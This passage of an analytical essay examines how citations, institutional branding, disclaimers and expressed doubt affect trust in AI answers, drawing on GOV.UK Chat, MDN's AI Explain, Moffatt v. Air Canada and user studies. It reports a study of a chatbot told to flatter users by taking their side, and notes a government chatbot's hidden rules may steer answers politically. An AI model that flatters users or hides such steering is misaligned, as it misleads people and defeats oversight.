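In votes on real conversations, by contrast, answers with more citations tended to win. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side and picked the better one. They collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks and estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. The weight for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that if two answers were otherwise equal, one with a lead of one standard deviation in citations would get roughly 55% of the votes.

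A language model then compared claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their claim had a weight of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had almost the same, 0.273. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded links without noticing whether the pages were relevant.

These are correlations. People also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations, and a system that cites more pages may be better in other ways. Answers that cited Wikipedia won less often and answers that cited technical forums won more often, so voters may have looked at where a link led even when they didn't read the page. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these voters chose between answers to their own questions. A company that trained its model on such votes would be rewarding it for adding links whether or not they helped.

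### From stated trust to behavior

Most of these results are ratings, and people may rate an answer highly without acting on it. Kim and colleagues measured something closer to behavior. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, each with a reply from an invented model called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation. Some had three links, all to real and relevant pages. The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

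| Theta's reply | Right answer, no links | Right answer, links | Wrong answer, no links | Wrong answer, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Links made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, which is the pattern of appropriate reliance. The gain was smaller when Theta also explained its answers, as most documentation assistants do. Even with links, about three-quarters of participants followed a wrong answer that came with an explanation.

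This is the best evidence in favor of citations. But the linked pages were generally accurate, so anyone who opened one was likely to find correct information. Kim and colleagues warn that junk links might make a bad answer look more trustworthy. Only one study measured behavior, and it used good links. The studies that used bad links measured ratings, so none of them shows whether a bad link leads people to act on a wrong answer.

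The topics in the largest experiment also limit what we can learn from it about documentation. Many people already have opinions about gun control and immigration, and a link may not change them. Li and Aral found a significant effect of references for only three of their nine questions: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of police and inflation. Few customers have an opinion on how long a database company keeps deleted records, so it is reasonable to guess that they might rely more on whatever cues the page offers, but these experiments did not test that.

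Users may also learn from experience which links to believe. Both experiments with bad links date from early 2024, and people have used these tools a great deal since. Warren and colleagues found that once they told participants whether the answer was right, the effects of all the indicators disappeared and correctness dominated the ratings, so people do respond to errors they know about. But a documentation assistant's users seldom get such clear feedback. A customer on the Basic plan discovers the missing exception on day ten, when the record is gone, or never discovers it if they don't need the record.

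Without feedback, people may learn to look less. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants with references spent longer than the other groups on the first three answers, but the difference later shrank. They were no more likely to react to a bad link in the first answer, which they studied longest, than in a later one.

### When a link is an honest signal

A link lets users check an answer themselves, which is useful even if nobody has looked at the page. It can also serve as a sign that someone has already checked the answer, but that sign is misleading unless it depends on the result of a check.

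Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 statements and the documents support 900 of them. One version adds a link to every statement. Another adds a link only if software compares the statement with the passage and finds that the passage supports it. This software passes 95% of supported statements and 20% of unsupported ones.

| Rule for adding links | Statements with a link | Share of these supported | Statements without a link | Share of these supported |
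|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 90% | 0 | |
| Only after a passed check | 875 | 98% | 125 | 36% |

Under the first rule, every statement has a link, so the links don't help the user decide which statements to believe. Under the second, the user can learn something from whether a link is present. This benefit depends on the quality of the check. Small checking models tend to miss changed dates, so an operator should measure the two pass rates before relying on them.

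The second rule also requires a sacrifice from the operator, which helps make it believable. Liao and Sundar borrow the idea from evolutionary psychology that a signal stays reliable if faking it requires too great a sacrifice. Adding a link to a bad answer requires almost none. Withholding links from 125 statements hurts the operator, because users like those in the study by Kim and colleagues will be suspicious of those statements, including the 45 that are supported.

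Some evidence suggests that links with a firm basis can improve judgment. For *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyzes records of website visits. The software stores each calculation in a table, and the chatbot links every figure in its answer to the relevant entry. A user who points at "31.3%" sees that it is the difference between the 67.3% of South African mobile visitors who put something in their cart and the 36% who reached the checkout.

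In two experiments with 90 people each, such links made correct claims seem more accurate than no explanation did, and made incorrect claims seem less accurate than either no explanation or program code did. A warranted cue should have both effects. But unlike ordinary citations, the links recorded how the software got the figure and showed the evidence without making the user leave the page. The experiments can't separate the effects of these two features, and showing the evidence on the same page may explain much of the benefit.

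An operator that doesn't check its links can cancel the false implication by adding a line such as "We have not compared this answer with the page", much as the passer-by can add that the garage may be closed. GOV.UK Chat's earlier label, "check this answer", came closer to doing this than its later heading, "GOV.UK pages used in this answer". The later heading states outright what was only implied before about where the answer came from, so the operator has to be able to back it up.

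Testing could show whether users take in such a line. The database company could show customers the answer "30 days" with a link to the deletion page, a link to the billing page, or no link, and record how many in each group rely on the answer without asking support staff. If the billing link persuades as many people as the deletion link, customers are responding to the presence of a link rather than to what the linked page says.

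## When an institution's name stands behind the answer

People already trust GOV.UK, so they are more likely to believe an answer that links to it than one that links to an unknown website. Civil servants write and review its pages, and the department that publishes a page is responsible for it. An assistant on an official site gives unreviewed answers under the same name. A user who has relied on the pages for years may therefore trust the chat from the first question, although only the pages have a record of being reliable.

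### Three things a name can imply

A user who sees an institution's name on an answer may infer that the text comes from the institution, which has checked it and will honor it. On an ordinary page, all three are usually true, so readers rarely have a reason to separate them. Suppose the database company puts its logo above the assistant, which then answers, "30 days, and support staff can restore them."

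| What the customer may infer | Manual page | Chat answer |
|---|---|---|
| The text comes from the company | Staff wrote it | A model wrote it, from staff's text and perhaps from its memory |
| The company has checked it | An editor approved it | Nobody read it before the customer did |
| The company will honor it | Usually | Unknown until a customer asks |

Someone who has lost a record cares most about the last row. If the company restores every record its assistant called recoverable, the customer is protected even if nobody checked the answer. A company can also test its assistant carefully and still refuse to act on the assistant's answers.

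An answer's origin is harder to judge than it looks, because whoever runs the assistant also decides which questions it may answer. The US government's America.gov attributes its AI answers to "official government sources". On launch day, 29 September 2026, it answered that such sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome of the 2020 election, contradicting President Trump. The site began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report.

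The next morning, the chatbot told a reporter for the news site Axios, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) writes that a colleague in Arkansas asked the same question and the chatbot answered that Joe Biden had won. By the time the article appeared, Lotz was getting answers again too.

There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question close to a model's threshold for being too political may fall on either side by chance. America.gov also runs on two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may treat such questions differently, and it may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation for evaluating AI, agreed that the cause could be chance but said the site's hidden rules might also be steering answers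 toward what the president or his party wants. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the government has not published those rules.

The federal records of the election did not change overnight. Even if every sentence the chatbot wrote came from an official page, its users would not have known that a person or a random process was deciding whether they saw it. A label such as "from official sources" describes only the documents, not that decision.

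### GOV.UK Chat, from the first pilot to the app

In 2023 the Government Digital Service tested its chatbot with colleagues, then with a dozen users, and then invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. Of the 157 who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful. But the agency's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK, and that the tool sometimes presented false information as fact. Some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of the "credibility and duty of care" they associated with the GOV.UK brand.

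The phrase "duty of care" suggests that these users considered the government's obligations to them as well as the source of the text. They seem to have reasoned that a government with such obligations would not offer a tool that misinforms them. One reader, Michael G, commented under the post that this was why chatbots should not be on GOV.UK.

Further research turned up three mistaken beliefs, which the Government Digital Service listed in November 2024:

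- Answers would be inaccurate only if the user made a mistake in asking.
- Answers could not be inaccurate, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- Users would be able to spot any inaccuracies themselves.

Each belief weakens a different safeguard. People who blame their own wording will rephrase the question instead of checking the answer. People who think that information from GOV.UK can't be wrong have confused the pages with a model's summary of them. People who expect to notice errors have little reason to open the links. This last belief is probably the hardest to change, because people don't learn from errors they miss.

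The team also tested different logos and styles for the tool, including some deliberately provocative designs, to find out which elements mattered to people. Users took GOV.UK's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. To make clear that the chatbot was experimental while protecting the GOV.UK brand, the designers gave it an avatar, animations, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental", none of which a visitor would expect on an ordinary GOV.UK page. They avoided pictures of robots and magic, which they thought would obscure how the technology works.

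A different look can prompt users to ask whether the usual standard applies, but it can also make the tool more likable. Users told the team that the color yellow made the tool feel friendlier, and people won't necessarily doubt a friendly tool. The team presents the "check this answer" links as a way to catch errors, but found that users also took the linked pages as a sign of credibility.

The team tried warning users with a short text on the start page and with a separate page headed "before you start", but neither worked well enough. It then moved the warnings into the chat, as a series of messages timed so that users could read each one before the next appeared. Users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained that a model can hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and that a wrong answer can sound confident.

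They also described these risks as limits of all generative AI, so that users would not see them as faults specific to GOV.UK Chat. This is accurate and protects the brand. But many of the tool's inaccurate answers are incomplete rather than invented, and a general warning about invented facts doesn't prepare users to look for a missing exception.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat could contain inaccurate information, so more than one in five did not, even with the strongest version of the warning. The team reports that understanding was much higher than before, but it had earlier asked about it in a slightly different way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Participants who knew that the tool could be inaccurate in general may still not have doubted a wrong answer when they saw one.

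Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. By March 2026, accuracy had risen from 76% to 90%, which the Government Digital Service attributes to its data scientists' work and to better models.

Higher accuracy makes the warnings more necessary in one respect. People in the app pilot asked about four questions each. If errors are independent, the chance that all four answers are accurate is about 33% at the old rate and 66% at the new one. Most users would now see no errors in their first few answers, and their experience would support the belief that the tool doesn't make any.

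User satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. Just under 65% of users surveyed after the 2023 pilot were satisfied, compared with 64% after the app pilot. The app survey seems to have had only 45 responses, so these figures can't rule out a real change, but they show no sign that users noticed better answers.

For the app, the team cut the introduction to three messages. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, said in a comment that these explain what the tool is for and what it covers, suggest double-checking answers, and describe how the government uses conversation data. People may well pay more attention to a shorter introduction. But the March report, which lists user trust among the things the team measured, gives no new figure for how many people understand that answers can be wrong. The 80% figure is for the longer introduction, which app users no longer see.

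The chatbot became available to GOV.UK app users in a quiet release on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. The help page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, calls the tool "experimental" and recommends checking each answer against the linked pages. Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) also still describes it as experimental, and the app itself is a beta version.

In its launch announcement, by contrast, the Government Digital Service wrote that the chatbot helps people find and understand "trusted information", and called it the biggest change in how people interact with government content since GOV.UK began in 2012. It also listed as a safeguard that the tool "does not attempt to provide advice". But someone who asks whether they must repay a winter fuel payment and reads "No", as in the tax group's test, has good reason to treat the reply as advice, even if the chatbot's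 makers see a clear difference between information and advice.

More than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks between the quiet release and the launch. If most of these questions were within scope, and the tool answered and erred as often as in its pilot, it gave roughly 1,300 inaccurate answers. Calling the tool "experimental" is honest about this, but the label becomes less informative the longer a government keeps it on a service it is promoting to the whole country.

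### An AI button on a reference page

In 2023 a similar attempt failed within three days. MDN is a reference site for web developers run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. On 28 June it launched AI Explain, a button on code examples that generated an explanation of the code. At about the same time it launched AI Help, which answered questions using MDN's articles and listed the ones it had used. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but AI Explain worked without any MDN text.

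MDN's *Reflections on AI Explain*, the site's account of what went wrong, describes how the team tested the tool. They generated an explanation for each of the site's 25,820 code examples and had a stronger model, GPT-4, rate the explanations as accurate, somewhat inaccurate or incorrect. People then examined a random sample of the poorly rated ones and concluded that the tool helped in enough cases to justify a trial. The team wanted it to be "helpful rather than matching our reference documentation's exact quality and precision", reasoning that beginners also learn from other people who are sometimes wrong.

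Many developers rejected a lower standard on a site they used for its precision. A complaint on GitHub, where MDN's contributors work, drew 1,287 upvotes and 115 comments. TechSpot quoted Eevee, a developer who objected that answers on a technical reference now "may be correct by happenstance". People shared eleven examples of bad explanations. In one that Mozilla itself published, the tool described a page layout with two rows and two columns, although the code defined only two rows.

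MDN switched AI Explain off about twelve hours after the complaint. It had been live for 65 hours and had generated 44,229 explanations. Users had voted on about 3% of these, and 69% of the votes were favorable. Other features of the site typically score 70% to 75%, and the new sidebar filter scored 72%, so the votes barely distinguished a tool with serious factual errors from a simple filter. A participant in *New questions from the Postmortem Article*, a later GitHub discussion, gave a likely reason: the beginners MDN built the tool for were the least able to recognize a wrong explanation.

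Mozilla's *Responsibly empowering developers with AI on MDN* offered a defense similar to the British one. It described the AI tools as an "overlay" and said the human-written documentation would always remain available and clearly marked as such. But AI Explain appeared on the documentation page itself, next to examples that experts had written, and a mark on the human-written text is of little use to someone reading the generated text beside it.

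In its own account, MDN admitted that opening the tool to everyone without clearly marking it as experimental had been a mistake. It also named two faults that no label could have fixed. The team should have given the model relevant MDN articles, because the model's own knowledge ended in 2021, and should have retested when OpenAI updated the model shortly before the launch. MDN traced four of the eleven bad examples to that update. Its promised changes included clear experimental labels, trials only with logged-in users or volunteers, and a link under every AI Help answer for reporting errors.

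AI Explain was a 2023 product built on a now very old model, so its error rate is not evidence about current tools. But the objection to publishing text that falls below the site's own standard applies whichever model is used.

MDN's *AI Help* describes the surviving feature as a tool for logged-in users that displays the pages it consulted. The tool can also answer questions that MDN does not cover, but it is then supposed to indicate that the information comes from elsewhere. This notice is useful because readers might otherwise assume that everything on the site comes from MDN, though it works only if the software can reliably distinguish MDN's information from other information.

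MDN also supplies its documentation to other companies' AI tools through an experimental connection. MDN says it aims to give these tools current information in place of what their models learned in training. In a test that MDN reported in 2026, a coding assistant without the connection wrongly said that Firefox did not support a feature for communicating with serial devices. With the connection, it answered correctly. Because the answer carries another company's name, a developer who gets a bad explanation is less likely to assume that MDN's editors approved it.

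### A customer who relied on the chatbot

Air Canada has had to settle in public who pays when a user acts on a wrong answer, which neither the British government nor Mozilla has had to do. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already traveled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

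The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the airline's page on the subject, which contradicted the reply by stating that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt paid full fare for flights to Toronto and back, applied for the discount within the week and did not get it. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

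Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It added that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. It also relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the passenger reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the case met all of these conditions. He called the idea that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot is part of the airline's website and the airline is responsible for everything there.

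Rivers's reasoning about the correct page is the most relevant to source links. Air Canada had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part was accurate and the other was not. The airline had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages for the difference between the full and reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

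In effect, Moffatt received the discount that the chatbot had promised. Legally, though, Rivers compensated Moffatt for a careless statement rather than enforcing a promise. The distinction could matter where an assistant promises something worth more than what the user lost by believing it.

The decision is a weak guide to other cases. In an email to fellow law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed". Air Canada provided no details of how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not depend on the use of a language model. The duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer, and a government that publishes free guidance may not be in the same position.

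The decision also leaves open whether a warning to check a chatbot's answers would protect the institution from liability. Nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada's chatbot gave one, but GOV.UK Chat and many others do. A court might find it unreasonable to rely on an answer after such a warning. Users would then bear the losses from errors, even though the answers would be no more accurate. Or the court might share Rivers's doubts about expecting customers to check one part of a website against another.

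### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act addresses a more basic misunderstanding, that people may not realize they are dealing with a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are informed they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets this requirement. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

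The duty covers chatbots for customer support and public services. It applies to a public authority that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name, and it can apply to providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. It exempts cases where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose users might think a person wrote the replies. The database company's public assistant would therefore probably need a notice.

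One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, legal assistance and complaint handling. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, nor is a vague word like "assistant".

According to the Commission, the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. But it only requires the provider to disclose that the user is dealing with an AI system. It does not require the provider to say which documents the system searched, how old they are, whether anyone checked the answers or how often they are wrong. One of the Commission's model notices reads simply "You are interacting with an AI system".

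Such a notice helps people who think an employee is typing. It would not correct any of the three beliefs the Government Digital Service found, because people held them about a tool they knew was a chatbot. GOV.UK Chat's advice to double-check answers already goes further than Article 50(1).

Article 50(2) is also relevant to documentation assistants. It requires providers to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Readers can't see these marks, so the marks don't help them decide whether to believe an answer.

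Under Article 50(4), an organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption thus depends on the review and responsibility that an institution's name normally implies. Similarly, the European Commission considers a notice unnecessary for chat replies that people have properly reviewed and sent themselves. A well-informed user could therefore take an AI notice as a hint that nobody has reviewed the answer, but providers do not have to say so.

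Other laws fill part of the gap. EU consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading people about a product's main characteristics, whether or not the use of AI is obvious. A company that advertises an assistant as answering only from its manual might have to defend that description if the assistant also answers from model memory.

### Whether a different look is enough

Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council, a local authority in England, raised the main objection to GOV.UK Chat in a comment on the design team's post. Dixon wrote that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining to people why the product wasn't good enough, and asked why GOV.UK would use a tool that could undermine credibility built over years instead of waiting until hallucinations were gone. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023 and that testing in the open would help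 the team find and fix problems. This is a good defense of running a trial, but it doesn't settle whether an institution should put its name to the answers in the meantime, even though the trial has since become a national service.

The best argument for releasing an imperfect official assistant is that people who don't get an answer from one may ask a general assistant instead. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, so waiting for perfection would leave those people with more errors. Distinct branding lets the institution offer a useful assistant while making clear that its answers are not reviewed pages.

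But the comparison has to include how readily people believe each tool. Suppose the official assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a general one 20%. If the government's name leads users to act on every wrong answer from the official assistant, while they act on only half of those from the general one, both mislead users in 10 cases out of 100. The official assistant is then no safer, though it may still be the better choice overall because it gives more right answers.

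Distinct branding is meant to prevent this, but it has limits. GOV.UK Chat has GOV.UK in its name, opens inside the GOV.UK app and links to GOV.UK pages. People use it because it is official, so it is hard to then ask them to discount the name. The team's published findings also don't separate the effects of the avatar, the label and the messages, so it is unclear how much the different look contributed to the 80%. A fair test would show people the same wrong answer with and without the crown, and record how many acted on it in each case.

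Errors can also reduce readers' trust in the pages. Kyle Kingsbury, who tests databases, argues that using language models erodes trust in documentation and in the organizations that produce it (quoted in Willison, 2026). If readers can no longer tell which of an institution's words a person has checked, they may stop assuming that any of them are correct.

An institution can publish only what it will stand behind without guaranteeing that every answer is right. It can stand behind an answer by correcting any mistake and bearing the loss when someone reasonably relied on it. Requiring every answer to be right seems too strict, since employees also make mistakes on the telephone, and few people would close the phone lines for that reason.

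A company can estimate the cost of that commitment. If the database company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, 1,000 are wrong, one in 50 of those causes a loss and the average loss is $150, honoring the answers would cost about $3,000 a month. Without the commitment, customers lose the same $3,000. A company that finds this too expensive is asking its customers to take a risk that it won't take itself, even if it gives the assistant a yellow avatar.

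Governments have less freedom, since a chatbot's mistake can't normally entitle someone to a benefit that the law denies. A tax authority could still waive a penalty for a person who followed the official assistant in good faith. That person would need proof, so an institution that meant to honor its assistant's answers would let users keep a dated copy. Moffatt had a screenshot, but GOV.UK Chat's help page recommends clearing the chat, which deletes the earlier questions and answers, before changing the subject.

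Human review is also more practical than it sounds for some material. A participant in the MDN discussion asked why the site could not show only explanations that knowledgeable people had vetted. Reviewing one explanation for every code example, at five minutes each, would have taken about 2,150 hours, a little over a year of one person's work. Staff can't review answers to questions nobody has asked yet, but many people ask the same things, so staff could approve answers to the most common questions and recheck them whenever the underlying page changes. Those answers could display the crown. Only answers that no one has read would then have the experimental look, which would give users a reason to notice the difference.

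## Saying how sure the system is

A mark that appears on every unreviewed answer doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A statement of confidence can be more useful because it can vary from answer to answer. For example, an assistant can state one retention period without a caveat and add "I'm not sure" to another.

### Three doubts in one phrase

Suppose the database company's assistant replies, "I'm not sure, but the company probably keeps deleted records for 30 days." The reply could reflect any of three doubts, and the customer would need to respond differently to each.

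| What is in doubt | How it could go wrong | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the search found the right page | It found the billing page and missed the deletion page | Search the manual again |
| Whether the page supports the statement | The page gives 30 days for closed accounts, not deleted records | Read the linked passage |
| Whether the statement is true | The page is clear, but nobody has updated it | Ask support staff |

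A single percentage combines separate sources of error. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the search found the right page, a 95% chance that the answer then matches the page, and a 98% chance that the page is correct. Ignoring lucky guesses, the answer has an 84% chance of being right (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98). A customer who sees only "84%" can't tell that the search is the weakest step, and may read the linked page closely when looking for another would be better.

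### What "80% sure" should mean

Confidence is calibrated if the share of right answers matches the stated figure. Of 300 answers marked "80% sure", 240 should be right. The table shows invented results for an assistant that gives 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 564 | 94% | 1 point |
| 80% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 15 points |
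| 50% | 100 | 41 | 41% | 9 points |

The assistant is overconfident at every level, most at 80%. The average gap, weighted by each level's share of the answers, is 6 points (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 9). Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence figure useful. This assistant gets 800 of its 1,000 answers right, so it could mark every answer "80% sure" and have no calibration error. But that label wouldn't help users choose which answers to believe. The imperfect labels in the table are more useful, because an answer marked 95% is more than twice as likely to be right as one marked 50%.

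### Warnings that never change

A warning that "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness as a constant 80% confidence score. It applies to every answer, so readers can't use it to tell which ones are wrong. It could still prompt people to think harder or check more, as introductory warnings like GOV.UK Chat's are meant to do.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

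Students in both groups rarely took the advice, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. The trial can't show whether the warning helped anyone tell good advice from bad, because every case fitted both diagnoses.

Bo and colleagues got the best result for a fixed warning with a disclaimer that told people to verify the advice and adapt it to their own problem. It improved appropriate reliance on logic questions but not on estimates of the number of beans in a jar. On the logic questions, the share of good advice that people followed rose from 66% to 71%, and the share of bad advice that they rejected rose from 44% to 56%. Neither change was significant alone, but the ratio between following good advice and following bad advice rose significantly, from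 1.17 to 1.62.

That was one of twelve such comparisons across the three interventions, so a result this strong could easily be chance. Each participant also answered only two questions of each type. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

Warnings can also change opinions more than actions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side. One group saw no banner, and another saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect. Two other groups saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and for one of these groups the warning added that this can harm relationships.

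Both explicit warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how right people thought they had been (a fall of 0.08 or 0.09) or whether they intended to repair the conflict. The effects on trust and on how right people felt are so close in size that the contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The contrast is clearest for the intention to repair the conflict, which the stronger warning barely changed. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about factual mistakes have the same limits.

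*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews such experiments and concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organizations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. The review finds it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail, which helped users catch errors in an experiment covering three kinds of task.

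The database company could apply this by testing its assistant on each topic. If most errors were about plan limits, the assistant could add "Limits differ by plan, and this answer may leave yours out" only to answers about limits. Unlike "AI can make mistakes", that warning would prepare a Basic customer for the missing exception.

### Doubt about one answer

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of wording doubt about a particular answer. In the experiment, 404 people in the US answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up anywhere. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from an invented search tool that was wrong on half the questions. In two of these groups, half of the tool's answers opened with doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's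 not clear, but it seems..."). Some of the same researchers later ran the experiment with the invented model Theta.

| Group | Agreed with the tool | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Compared with plain answers, answers that expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure") significantly lowered users' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had no significant effect on either measure. But the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person doubt works better.

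An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that the two wordings worked in different ways. The table shows how often participants answered correctly, split by whether the tool's answer was right and whether it expressed doubt.

| What participants saw | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
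| First-person group, answer with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People in the first-person group caught more of the tool's errors even when an answer expressed no doubt (43.6%, against 33.0% with plain answers). The first-person wording may have made them warier of the tool in general. People in the impersonal group caught more errors only on answers that expressed doubt, which is how a signal about a single answer should work. These figures are estimates from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

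Kim and colleagues assigned the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It could still help because the tool was wrong half the time. If an assistant that is right nine times out of ten expressed impersonal doubt at random, and its users reacted as this group did, then for every 100 answers expressing it, they would make about 10.5 more mistakes on the correct answers and 1.5 fewer on the wrong ones. If users react this way, impersonal doubt reduces mistakes overall only when more than about 43% of the answers expressing it are wrong.

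Participants also had to guess the reason for the doubt. Of the 186 who saw an expression of doubt, 102 thought the tool couldn't answer that particular question, for instance because it had found nothing, found conflicting pages or failed to understand them. People who saw the impersonal wording more often blamed the sources or the difficulty of the question (51.5%, against 41.3% for the first-person wording). People who saw the first-person wording, "I'm not sure", more often blamed the tool's own limits (20.7%, against 7.4%). A few participants thought the company was protecting itself from liability.

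First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the tool again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal doubt. A company may therefore prefer the impersonal wording to keep people using its tool, regardless of how the wording affects their accuracy.

Expressions of doubt help readers more when they match the model's internal confidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues that found a systematic gap between what models can answer correctly and what readers think the models can answer correctly. When the wording of an answer reflected the model's internal confidence, the gap narrowed and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

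### Doubt beside a link

Most documentation assistants would show a statement of doubt alongside a citation. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this combination with six people in a pilot, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in November 2025. Participants decided whether to adopt a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Some answers began "I'm not sure", and every answer had a button that opened either a relevant or an unrelated source.

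| Source | Adopted without doubt | Adopted with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Unrelated | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that doubt reduced adoption when the source was unrelated but had little effect when it was relevant. Each percentage is based on 60 answers, and adoption fell by six answers with unrelated sources and four with relevant ones. The claimed difference is therefore only two answers, and the paper reports no significance test.

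Doubt also made people open the source more often, 70% of the time instead of 30%. This effect is much larger and is plausible, but six people are too few to estimate its size. The adoption figures are hard to reconcile. If they are simple shares of answers, people who did not open the source adopted about 99% of answers with an unrelated source but only 62% of those with a relevant one, although they could not tell which was which. The pilot does little more than justify a proper experiment.

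### Coloring the doubtful number

A color can mark the exact part of an answer that may be wrong. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length, so each choice had a right answer. In the second experiment, 120 people each made three choices with an AI search tool. One group saw plain text, another saw low-confidence measurements in red, and the third also saw high-confidence measurements in green.

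The tool was mostly right on the first two choices, and all three groups did well. On the last choice, its first reply often contained a wrong measurement. The table shows how many people then chose the right car, and how reliable they rated the tool's results at the end.

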